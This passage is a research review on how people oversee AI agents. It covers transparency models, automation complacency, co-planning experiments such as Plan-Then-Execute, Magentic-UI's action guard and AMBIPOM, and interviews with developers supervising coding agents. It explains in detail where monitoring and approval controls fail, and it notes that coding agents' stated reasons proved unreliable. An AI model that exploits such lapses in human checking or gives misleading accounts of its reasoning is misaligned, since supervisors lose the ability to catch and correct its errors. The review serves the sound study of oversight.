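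Parasuraman and colleagues, in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), tested a simple playbook in three experiments with a computer version of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots against an equally large team. They called plays, steered robots from point to point by hand, or did both. The researchers concluded, from what they described as initial evidence, that the flexible interface improved overall system performance.

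Miller and Parasuraman argue that delegation keeps the supervisor's workload manageable, not necessarily that it reduces it. A supervisor who can give orders at several levels of detail also has to decide which level to use, and that takes attention. A July 2007 report by the contractor Perceptronics Solutions noted that little empirical research existed on how people supervise uncrewed vehicles. Success at capture the flag is also an indirect measure of oversight, since a team can win without its supervisor ever having to notice that a play was wrong for the situation.

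### Showing the plan, the reasons and the expected result

A supervisor who has learned a play knows roughly what the machine will do, but when the machine composes its own plan, she has to find out what is in it. The situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014, divides the information an interface might show her into three levels. The levels correspond to an older account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next.

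| Level | What the interface shows | In the account-removal task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current goal, plan and actions | Delete 12,000 accounts in 24 batches |
| 2 | The reasons for the plan | These accounts have had no purchase for two years |
| 3 | The projected outcome and its uncertainty | 12,000 customers lose access, and an unknown number of them still use their accounts |

The first level would have added nothing to what the shop's supervisor already believed. The second would have shown her what the agent counted as "inactive", and the third would have shown her why that mattered.

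*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on the model in which participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Each participant carried out eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or fresh intelligence. The shop's plan had the same kind of fault, since it was sensible given what the agent knew but wrong given what the supervisor knew.

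Participants performed better as the agent became more transparent, and they trusted it more and found it easier to use. Their workload and response times did not rise, whereas earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed responses. But people have an obvious reason to read an agent's explanations when it is wrong in three missions out of eight. A supervisor whose agent errs once in a hundred jobs may stop opening them.

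In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir later reviewed the experiments and found that transparency had a promising overall effect on situation awareness and performance, without adding mental workload. This is encouraging, but it only partly answers whether transparency improves oversight. Performance can improve because people reject more bad plans or because they accept more good ones, and an average over both doesn't separate them.

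The quality of the explanation matters too. In one of two experiments for the US Army, seeing an agent's reasoning made people less likely to accept its recommendations uncritically. When the researchers added information that left the reasoning ambiguous, uncritical acceptance returned and performance fell. In the second experiment, participants knew more about the situation themselves. They rejected more of the agent's recommendations, and seeing its reasoning made little difference. For some tasks, it may therefore be better for the supervisor to focus on the facts of the case than on the agent's explanation.

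People can also take in only so much information. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, Scali and Macredie argue that transparency breaks down under time pressure, when the machine can predict events that the person can't, or when there are too many things to keep track of. They imagine a machine navigator that gives a human driver the exact position of every place to visit. As new places arrive faster, it switches to describing which areas are crowded and gives the exact position of only the next stop. The driver and the navigator must both have practised with both kinds of description beforehand.

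Scali and Macredie offer this as a hypothesis and report no data. It fits delegated office work well, where nobody will read 12,000 rows. The shop's agent could instead have grouped the accounts by whether the customer had bought something and whether they had logged in, and shown the number in each of the four groups. The supervisor would have seen 3,000 accounts in a group she wanted to keep. But a summary by country and year of registration would have been just as short and would have hidden the mistake, so somebody has to know which distinctions matter before choosing the summary.

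### What people gained from knowing the machine

Transparency concerns a particular plan, but a supervisor can also learn in advance how the machine works and what it is trying to do. Several experiments at Georgia Tech tested whether this knowledge helps.

*Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) treated the problem as one of matching expectations. Participants made decisions with an AI on a map-based task. Some had complete knowledge of both the task and the AI, some of the AI only, and some of neither. One version of the AI aimed for the best team score, which the researchers counted as having a model of the user, and the other aimed only for its own best score.

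Participants scored 12.8% lower when their knowledge of the task was incomplete, and 22.2% lower when their knowledge of the AI was also incomplete. Giving the AI a model of the user raised scores by 5.3%, which could have been due to chance, but it saved participants about eight seconds and five clicks.

In this experiment, participants who knew little about the AI but worked with the version that took account of them put in less effort than any other group. They also scored significantly worse than participants in pairs where each side had a model of the other. This should worry a supervisor, because an agent that fits smoothly into her work may give her a false sense that they understand each other. Walsh and Feigh presented the experimental findings as preliminary.

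In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh studied people who were each in charge of two AI agents. They recruited 80 people online and divided them into four groups of 20. In each of 12 rounds, participants managed relief after a storm by placing food and a generator on a city map. One agent suggested where to put the food and the other where to put the generator, and each was right half the time. The agents also condensed a map of flooding and a map of no-go areas into one. For half the participants, both agents supplied the same condensed map. For the rest, each agent supplied its own version, and in six of the 12 rounds the versions conflicted because one was wrong.

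Before starting, half of each group received a briefing that explained how the two agents could disagree and how this affected the maps. The researchers expected the briefing to help, especially when the agents conflicted. It made no significant difference to scores when the agents were consistent (p = 0.84), and when they conflicted, participants without the briefing scored higher.

The click and timing records may explain why. Unbriefed participants saw two conflicting maps, and they took longer, looked at more of the information and agreed with the agents less often than briefed participants. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the briefing gave people an "illusion of understanding" at first, which wore off with experience. The briefed group's scores rose significantly over the 12 rounds, by about 1.0 point a round, while the unbriefed group's rise of about 0.6 was not significant. But both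 estimates have a margin of 0.4, so the difference between them could easily be chance, and testing whether briefed people catch up would require a longer experiment.

The briefed participants did report less effort and mental demand when the agents conflicted. That helps someone with other work to do, but it may not help oversight. A supervisor who is told that an agent sometimes misreads dates could feel that she has dealt with the problem when she still has to check the dates. A briefing about an agent's faults would probably work better if it ended with a specific check for her to make.

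Few of these experiments directly measured whether the person and the machine shared a model. An exception is *Let's Think Together!*, in which Schelble and colleagues compared all-human teams of three with mixed teams that included one or two AI teammates. The teams allocated scarce emergency services in a simulation called NeoCITIES. Mixed teams developed their understanding in much the same way as all-human teams, and communication sped this up. But people in mixed teams trusted the AI teammates less and felt that the team shared less understanding, and the similarity of their mental models was inconsistent. Communicating about actions and stating shared goals helped mixed teams in particular.

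### Learning where a machine goes wrong

For someone who must accept or reject a machine's output, it is most useful to know where the machine tends to fail. Bansal and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They showed experimentally that the shape of this boundary, as well as the system's accuracy, affects how well people learn the boundary and how well person and machine perform together.

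The boundary is easier to learn if it is parsimonious, meaning that a short description covers it, such as "the agent misjudges accounts that customers opened before 2019". A supervisor can learn that rule after seeing a few mistakes. A stochastic boundary, where the agent gets such accounts wrong only some of the time, is harder to learn. If the agent sometimes misjudges old accounts of foreign customers who once used a voucher, she may never work out the pattern. The number of features she has to consider in each case, which Bansal and colleagues call the dimensionality of the task, also affects what she learns.

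A company that chooses an agent by accuracy alone may choose badly. If a person will review the work, an agent with a 5% error rate whose errors are all on business accounts could be safer than one with a 3% error rate whose errors are spread across all accounts, because the reviewer can check every business account.

People also tend to start with generous expectations. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, the participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The AI was a language model that only answered questions, and the researchers had matched its performance on each topic to that of real people.

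Participants who received no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, and a human partner 0.8 points above. Those who learned the real scores after each set of 12 questions corrected their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after all 16 sets, they rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people. Feedback improved their estimates, but they received it after every set, whereas the supervisor of an agent often learns of a mistake weeks later, from a customer, or not at all.

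Walsh and Feigh found that untrained users could judge on average how accurate an AI was, but tended to sort systems into good and bad and neglect the grades in between. A supervisor who does this will trust a "good" agent with the cases it handles poorly.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction of Thoughts*, tried to build the knowledge of strengths and weaknesses into the division of work. Forty students labelled pictures that the researchers had distorted, for example by blurring or rotating them or reducing them to outlines. The experiment had three stages, at least a day apart:

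1. Each student labelled 120 pictures alone and then described which kinds were hard.
2. The student labelled 180 more with an AI's help. After every 30 pictures, the student revised a list of the kinds that a person should handle, and the interface put a warning sign on those.
3. For another 180 pictures, the student and the AI both proposed entries for the list, and the system merged the proposals.

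The merged list led to more accurate labels than the students' own lists. It also cut the time per picture by nearly a quarter compared with showing students the AI's answers, even counting the time spent negotiating. Students said they better understood where they and the AI were likely to make mistakes, and they had more confidence in the division of work.

However, every student did the stages in the same order, so those using the merged list had also had the most practice. A pilot study had led He and colleagues to expect a negligible learning effect, but a random order would have made the result more convincing. The task also suited the method, because the AI's accuracy for each type of distortion was fixed and the researchers supplied the vocabulary for describing the types. A supervisor and a database agent would have to identify and name categories such as "customers with guarantees"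 themselves.

He and colleagues also observed that students spent less time questioning the AI's answers and relied on the warning signs. This is efficient as long as the list of warning signs is right, but if it leaves out a kind of case that the AI handles badly, nothing prompts the person to check the answer.

### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its actual reliability justifies. It overlaps with automation bias, which leads people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error) or to follow a wrong recommendation despite other evidence against it (a commission error).

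In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right. Participants without the aid did better at the monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and the instruments. They already had all the information they needed, so better access to information would not have been enough to prevent these errors.

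Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had already studied how complacency develops, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group detected far fewer of the system's failures than those in the variable group. When monitoring the system was their only task, participants detected its failures well in both conditions.

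This second result matters a great deal for delegation. People can monitor a machine, but they do it badly when they have something else to do, as a supervisor who has delegated a task usually does. When the machine performs steadily, she can more easily turn her attention elsewhere, and she may have no reason to turn it back until after the failure.

A supervisor also gets less practice at catching mistakes when the machine is reliable. Suppose the shop's agent makes a mistake in one batch out of eight. In a run of 24 batches, she will find three mistakes on average, and she will keep checking. If it makes a mistake in one batch out of 500, she will check about 21 runs on average for each mistake she finds. After weeks of finding nothing, checking will seem like a waste of time to her, and she will have seen too few mistakes to know what they look like.

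A more reliable agent can still be safer even if its supervisor becomes complacent. In an invented example, a supervisor catches 80% of the mistakes of an agent that errs in 12.5% of batches, so mistakes get through in 2.5% of batches. If the agent errs in only 2% of batches and she grows complacent, catching only 30% of its mistakes, they get through in 1.4%. The danger is in giving the agent more authority on the assumption that she still catches 80%, for example by letting it delete accounts permanently because "a person reviews every batch".

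Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to reduce over-reliance. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to approve or abort a probe's landing. They judged a proposed trajectory from six charts, saw the recommendation of an "AI Mission Computer", and then made a final decision. The researchers had fixed the computer's responses in advance. One group had only the charts for their first judgment. The others first received information about the satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of them had to answer questions about it.

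The first phase involved 90 people and an AI that was always right. On average, participants' final answers agreed with the AI's about 90% of the time, whether or not they had the background information. People with the background mostly agreed with the AI before they saw its recommendation, while those without it more often changed their minds to match.

In the second phase, with another 90 people, the AI was right in only 60% of the landings and failed in a particular kind of weather. This time, when the AI was wrong, participants with more background information agreed with it less often (p = 0.0006), though those with the most still agreed roughly 40% of the time. Having more of it also increased effort and mental demand. Across all landings combined, the information had no statistically significant effect on final agreement.

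The design does not establish why the background helped. Participants may have learned that the AI failed in certain weather, or they may have seen the dust storm and judged the landing for themselves. Even if only the second explanation is true, a supervisor should see the last login dates and form her own view of a few accounts before she sees the agent's recommendation.

Asking people to engage more with the proposed plan helped less. Some participants had to mark each of the six charts as "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe" before deciding. Marking the charts made no significant difference to their agreement with the AI in either phase, and these participants tended to find the task more demanding and frustrating. A company that makes supervisors tick a box beside every step of an agent's plan should not assume that ticking boxes will lead them to reject more bad plans.

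The first phase also shows why complacency is hard to detect in ordinary work. While the AI was always right, the people who understood the situation and those who deferred to the AI reached nearly the same final decisions. A manager who looked only at the approvals could not have told the two groups apart until the AI made a mistake.

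## Experiments on agreeing plans with language-model agents

In most of the older experiments, a machine made a recommendation and a person accepted or rejected it. A language-model agent can write out a whole plan in ordinary sentences, and its supervisor can change any of them. In co-planning, the two draft and revise the plan together before the agent carries it out. The shop's supervisor could then have replaced "inactive" with "no purchase and no login" in a few seconds, but only if she had noticed that the word was a problem. Experiments so far give little reason to think that being able to edit a plan is enough to make people notice such problems.

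### What co-planning is supposed to do

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that shows how co-planning can work in practice:

1. The user types a task. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, judges whether the task is clear and asks a question if it isn't.
2. The Orchestrator writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language and assigns each step to an agent that browses the web, writes code or handles files.
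3. The user edits the steps or comments on them, and the Orchestrator revises the plan until the user accepts it.
4. During execution, the Orchestrator keeps checking its progress. If it decides that the plan has to change, it drafts a new one and asks for approval again.
5. An "action guard" holds back risky actions until the user approves them. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does, while a language model decides about doubtful cases such as clicking a button.

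Mozannar and colleagues hypothesise that co-planning exposes ambiguity early and lets users contribute what they know. In their example, an agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft sells the official one. They also expect that a user who has agreed a plan can watch the agent less closely. In the shop this would have made matters worse, because the supervisor would have watched less closely after an agreement that covered only the wording.

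The clarifying question in the first step probably would not have helped her either. The Orchestrator asks when a task seems unclear to it, and "remove the accounts that have been inactive for two years" seems clear. Magentic-UI can also save a finished task as a plan, so a wrong definition of "inactive" could be reused every time the shop cleaned up its database.

Mozannar and colleagues ran the benchmark tests without a user. The system did about as well as its autonomous predecessor, Magentic-One, on two sets of research questions, and with the model GPT-4o it completed 72.2% of a set of web-browsing tasks. These scores suggest that adding the controls did not make the agent less capable. Researchers would have to compare people with and without the controls to find out whether the controls help them.

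### The plan-then-execute experiment

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) made that comparison with 248 people recruited online. Each participant worked with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they had to approve each action, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

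Each participant did the same six tasks in random order. The agent's initial plans for three of them were correct: setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The other three plans had a flaw:

- In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.
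- In the credit-card task, the user gave only the last five digits of the card to be paid off. The plan had no step for looking up the full number.
- In the repair task, the plan for booking a television repair ended with a step for notifying the user, but the agent had no action for doing that. In the run that He and colleagues print, it submitted the repair request twice.

Participants who could edit plans saw a nested list of steps. They could rewrite, add or delete a step, or split a main step in two, and a button displayed the actions available to the agent. Participants who controlled execution saw each proposed action on a card with its settings, such as the currency and the amount. They could let it proceed, type feedback and get a new proposal, or choose an action and fill in the settings themselves. After an action ran, they could give feedback and repeat it. They could not go back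 to the plan, so someone who noticed during execution that the dollar sale was missing could not add it.

At each stage, participants were asked whether they trusted the plan, or the execution, to give a correct outcome, and answered yes or no. The researchers rated every final plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered all the requirements and details. Trust in a plan counted as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating. Trust in the execution counted as calibrated if the participant trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. A group's score is the share of its answers that were calibrated. In the groups without editing, a person who trusted every plan unread would score 0.50, because half the plans were flawed.

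### The results for the four hypotheses

The table gives the average plan rating and the share of correct results for each task. Where two ratings appear, they come from the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Initial plan rating | Rating after editing | Correct: no involvement | Correct: approving actions | Correct: editing plans | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
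| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Letting people edit plans did not make their trust in the plans better calibrated, although He and colleagues had expected it to. Calibration scores were 0.50 in both groups that could edit, and 0.50 and 0.51 in the groups that could not. The only task with a significant difference was the one about alarms, where calibration was worse with editing (0.80 and 0.90) than without it (0.94 and 0.97). Among people who could not edit, between 3% and 21% distrusted any given flawed plan. Across all participants, the correlation between a plan's rating and whether people trusted it was only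 0.06.

They also expected editing to improve performance. On average, it lowered plan ratings slightly but significantly and had no consistent effect on results. Editing helped in the currency task, where some participants split the faulty step and so obtained both transactions, but about nine in ten still got a wrong result. In the alarm task, editing led to significantly fewer correct results.

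Approving actions was meant to calibrate users' trust in the execution. The researchers tested this after excluding cases in which editing had made the plan worse. Calibration scores were 0.65 in both groups that approved actions and 0.66 and 0.64 in the two that did not, with no significant difference on any task. In the two groups that could not edit plans, the currency task always ended with a wrong result, yet 52% of those who only received the result and 56% of those who approved every action trusted the execution.

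The last hypothesis was that having people approve the agent's actions would improve performance. With the same cases left out, the two groups that approved actions got correct results in 53% and 58% of cases, compared with 54% and 50% for the other two groups. Correct results increased significantly only on the trip task. The plan for that task was right, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who saw the choice could correct it, though more than three-quarters of them still ended up with a wrong trip.

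Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and approving actions increased effort. People who edited plans had less confidence in them, and people who approved actions had less confidence in the execution. The trust scores show no sign that confidence fell mainly for flawed plans and wrong results, where lower confidence would have been useful. People who had used automated assistants more had slightly worse-calibrated trust in the results, with a correlation of −0.20.

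### Why editing made some plans worse

Ratings fell partly because three of the six plans started with the highest rating, so edits could not raise their ratings. But the repair plan, which had room to improve, also got worse.

Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Deleting a step also removed everything nested under it, including details the agent needed. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed, and anyone who thinks so will be tempted to delete steps. The alarm plan, for instance, had three main steps: set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday, cancel the one on Thursday, and set a new one for Thursday evening. Someone might delete the second step because the third seems to replace it, and would then be woken at 7:30 on Thursday. Participants may also have felt that they ought to change something because the researchers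 had just taught them four ways of editing.

Participants could see the list of available actions but not which action each step would produce. He and colleagues suggest displaying the predicted action beside each step while the user is still planning. In the shop, the equivalent would be to run the harmless query in step 2 during planning and show a few of the accounts it finds.

### Why plausible plans misled people

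The plans were orderly and mentioned almost everything the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." This plausibility is the likely cause of the misplaced trust, according to He and colleagues. The currency plan described both transactions in full, so even a careful participant who checked only whether it made sense would have approved it. To find the flaw, participants had to remember from the tutorial that the agent would take only one action for each main step.

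The shop's supervisor also approved a plan that made sense in writing. People are used to judging a colleague's plan by whether it is clear and complete, because someone who writes clearly has usually thought clearly. That test is less reliable for a language model, which writes clearly even when its plan won't work.

However, the trust scores for plans probably make participants look worse at judging plans than they were. Participants had to say whether a plan could give a correct outcome, but the researchers scored their answers against the plan's rating, which often did not match the outcome. The credit-card plan was rated 3, yet the agent got the right result in 78% of cases when nobody intervened, so participants who trusted it lost credit for a prediction that usually came true. The trip plan was rated 5 but led to a correct result in only 6% of such cases, so participants gained credit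 for trusting a plan that nearly always failed. The scores for trust in the execution do not have this problem. They support the more modest but still worrying conclusion that about half the participants trusted what the agent had done after it left out one of two transactions.

All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of higher stakes. The stakes were also imaginary, apart from a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

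### Which findings may depend on an old model

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations behind the models of 2026. Even with a plan rated 5, it got about a third of the tasks wrong, usually because it filled in a wrong setting or failed to produce a valid action. A current agent would probably choose a suitable itinerary more often, so the person who approves its actions would have less to correct. Many agents today also take as many actions as a step requires, so the flaw in the currency plan might no longer do harm.

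Newer models also write fewer faulty plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three models plan how to answer the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced five.

This changes how many plans editing repairs relative to how many it spoils. Suppose that editing repairs 12% of flawed plans and spoils 10% of correct ones. These rates are invented but close to some of those in the experiment. If half of 200 plans are flawed, editing repairs 12 and spoils 10. If only five are flawed, it repairs fewer than one and spoils about 20. A newer agent might object to an edit that breaks its plan, which would reduce the damage. Still, the better the agent plans, the more sensible it is for a supervisor to edit only when she can say what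 is wrong.

The finding that people trust plausible plans depends less on which model wrote them. Better models write at least as fluently, and a supervisor who rarely sees a faulty plan gets little practice in recognising one. The same difficulty produced complacency with earlier machines.

### Better tools for changing a plan

Perhaps people edited badly because the controls were crude. He, Kim and colleagues tested richer ones in AMBIPOM, a system in which a planner divides a question among four specialised agents for code, mathematics, web search and common sense. It draws the plan as a graph, with a box for each sub-task and arrows for the information that passes between them. Users can change the plan in several ways:

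- write a comment on the whole plan, after which the planner rewrites all of it;
- select some of the boxes and write a comment on those, after which the planner rewrites only that part;
- add, delete, connect or reword boxes by hand;
- merge several boxes into one or split one in two, either by hand or by letting the language model do it.

The baseline looked similar but let users only comment on the whole plan and make simple edits by hand. Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory used both systems, in a balanced order. With each system they answered four questions, such as how many chapters the *Harry Potter* books have on average, starting from a plan that could contain errors.

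| | Baseline | AMBIPOM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37 of 52 (71%) | 33 of 52 (63%) |
| Essential steps in the plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Time per task | 8.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Mental effort of direct editing (scale from 1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Rounds of editing and running | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Separate editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |

The richer tools made editing feel easier but did not produce better answers. With so few participants, a difference of four answers could easily be due to chance, and He, Kim and colleagues did not test these comparisons for significance. Still, the result does not support the idea that poor tools were the main obstacle. He, Kim and colleagues conclude that making a change is less of a bottleneck than checking it and fitting it into the rest of the plan.

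Users found changing boxes by hand laborious but predictable. Commenting on the whole plan was easy but seemed risky. One participant compared it to "rolling a dice" and worried that the planner would wreck parts that were already right. In a separate test without users, this fear proved mostly unfounded. The researchers damaged correct plans in known ways and had a model repair them from written feedback. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it left at least 97% of the unaffected steps unchanged for every type of damage. On arithmetic problems, 84% of the plans repaired this way gave the right answer, compared with 55% when the model saw and rewrote only the selected part. The gap was largest when the repair required merging parallel steps (76% against 2%) and nearly as large when it required a new step (86% against 13%).

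A correction to one step can evidently require changes elsewhere, and a planner given only that step will miss them. If the shop's supervisor redefines "inactive", the agent should reconsider the whole plan, including the summary in step 8, and then show her everything it has changed. But the feedback in this test named the exact steps to alter. When another model wrote the user's feedback on the 51 faulty plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewriting the whole plan led to a correct answer in only 20 cases.

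Participants wrote 178 comments. Of these, 169 were commands, such as an instruction to split a step, and only nine described what was wrong. A command is efficient for someone who knows the remedy, but like a military order without a statement of intent, it gives the agent no reasoning to apply to other steps.

He, Kim and colleagues also observed that participants checked less as the session went on. Early on they recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. The sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, so tiredness is a reasonable explanation. The researchers did not count the checks, but a similar decline is likely in offices, where a supervisor may review plans all day.

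### Dividing the steps between person and agent

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a document editor for researchers, goes further by letting people take over parts of the plan. A user highlights a question in her notes, the agent proposes a few plans for answering it, and she picks one. She can then edit the steps and assign each to herself or the agent. The agent can run its steps in one go or stop after each, and she can correct its output before it continues, for example by removing an irrelevant paper from a list. If an edit makes later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them.

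Sixteen researchers, mostly doctoral students in computer science, worked on open questions from their own projects using Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat (p = 0.005). Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session reading output and 15% correcting it, compared with 54% and 3% with the chat.

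Cocoa therefore made people more active, which is a precondition for catching mistakes. But Feng and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right or how many mistakes people missed. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and deleted about 16% of the items the agent found. Feng and colleagues take the low share of deletions as a sign that the agent was reasonably precise, but participants may also have overlooked bad items. The plan-then-execute experiment is a reason to take that possibility seriously. The chat also had no visible plan, so the comparison does not show which of Cocoa's features caused the difference.

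Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the laboratory, most had handed nearly everything to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially close reading and decisions about the direction of the research. Feng and colleagues attribute this to greater familiarity with the agent and more time to think about what to delegate. This is encouraging because knowing what to keep is part of a teamwork model, and it seems to take more than one session to develop. Several participants still couldn't tell what the agent was drawing on. One was unsure whether it used material from her other plans in a new one. It did, but nothing on the screen showed this.

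### Whether the agent asks

In all three of these user studies, people started with an existing plan. An agent that asked a good question first might have prevented some of the misunderstandings that people later failed to find. Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 that language models produced fewer grounding acts than people, but they had the models write turns in recorded conversations, which is different from accepting a job. Models have also changed since then.

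Lindley and colleagues cite newer studies by Dombi and colleagues (2025) and Poelitz and colleagues (2026) as finding that models can still fail to ask clarifying questions and are inconsistent about revealing their assumptions. Models may also clear up an ambiguity in the wording but miss a deeper difference between their understanding of the task and the supervisor's. The shop's agent might ask whether "two years" means 24 calendar months or 730 days, get an answer, and then delete every customer who had only logged in. The question would also make the supervisor more confident that the agent was being careful.

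The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of whether training or prompting has helped. Developers can change how readily an agent asks. In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator uses a short description of the user to decide when to turn to her. Mozannar and colleagues wrote this description so that the agent interrupts as little as possible, only for clarification or for help after the other agents have failed. They chose the wording through informal testing because they had no data that marked the right moment to interrupt. Neither the plan-then-execute experiment nor the user studies of AMBIPOM and Cocoa compared an agent that had instructions to ask with one that didn't, so it is still unknown whether such instructions lead to better agreement or only to more questions. A supervisor can make better agreement more likely by saying what the questions should be about, for example, "Before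 you plan, name the kinds of account on which my instruction could be read either way."

The person's answers matter as well. Lindley and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues (2026) in which people gave AI models infrequent and low-quality feedback. A supervisor also can't safely replace the exchange with a long document. Many teams now give agents context files, which are standing written instructions about a project. According to Lindley and colleagues, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that these files made agents more expensive to run and did not generally raise their success rate. An average over many tasks could hide a benefit on those that depend on local knowledge, such as what one shop means by a word. But the finding is evidence against assuming that more text about a job gives an agent a better understanding of it.

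### Thinking before seeing the plan

Everyone who edited a plan in these experiments saw the agent's version first. That saves work, but the person then starts from the agent's way of dividing up the task and looks for faults in it. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think for themselves before they can accept an AI's answer, for instance by asking for their own decision first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested them in AI-assisted decision-making and, according to Lindley and colleagues, found that the designs reduced over-reliance but placed an additional burden on the user.

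The test covered decisions rather than multi-step plans, so forcing functions are only a possible remedy for co-planning. They fit the evidence from the simulated Mars landings, where people with more background information followed a wrong recommendation less often. Marking charts as good or bad made no significant difference. The important factor seems to be whether people have something of their own to compare with the proposal.

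Before opening the plan, the supervisor in the shop could write down that she expects the job to remove about 9,000 accounts and that a customer who logged in last week should stay. With the first note, she would see that the count of 12,000 in step 3 looks wrong. The second would give her a specific case to ask the agent about. Writing the notes might take five minutes, and if she had to do it for every job, she would soon write whatever came to mind. Editing plans already left participants in the plan-then-execute experiment more frustrated and short of time, so it makes sense to reserve the extra work for jobs that are hard to reverse.

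### The missing test of a back-brief

None of the experiments with the plan-then-execute agent, AMBIPOM or Cocoa tested a true back-brief, or a briefing in which the supervisor questions the agent about difficult cases before approving its plan. A written plan is not a substitute, as the shop's case illustrates. Cocoa comes somewhat closer by offering the user several plans, because two plans based on different readings of the request would alert the user to the difference. But the agent may just as well offer several plans based on the same misreading.

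The case for using back-briefs with agents therefore still rests on evidence from people, mainly from hospital handovers, where the receiver's summary was one part of a larger programme. A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give supervisors an agent that has misread one term in the instruction, and show half of them only its plan. The other half would also see what the agent intends to do with three borderline cases and why. The researchers would count how many supervisors in each group stopped the faulty plan. They would also have to include correct plans, since a back-brief that made people reject everything would be useless. They would then have to let the agent run and check whether it handled the three cases as it had said it would.

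## Observations of people overseeing deployed agents

In most of the experiments on agreeing on plans, the researchers chose the tasks, and mistakes had little or no consequence for the participants. People who use agents at work decide what to delegate and are affected by the results. Researchers have studied them through interviews, workplace visits and agent companies' usage records. Nearly all of the people studied write software or do research, so they probably understand agents better than the average supervisor does.

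### How developers oversee coding agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve used agents every day. Twelve worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, because developers elsewhere hesitated to discuss confidential work. The researchers sought out heavy users at well-funded companies and expect other people to have the same difficulties, but worse.

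| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control (before giving the task) | Listed things the agent must never delete, ruled out code libraries, wrote standing instructions about the project | They knew little about how the agent worked or where their data went |
| Co-planning | Drafted plans with the agent, split up tasks, wrote key pieces of code themselves | They could not tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
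| Real-time monitoring | Glanced at the agent's actions, stopped runs that went wrong | The agent's stated reasons were unreliable, and corrections during a run often failed |
| Post hoc review | Read the changed code, ran tests, asked for summaries and diagrams | They had to understand code they had not written, and review it again after every correction |

The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so their questions partly produced this division.

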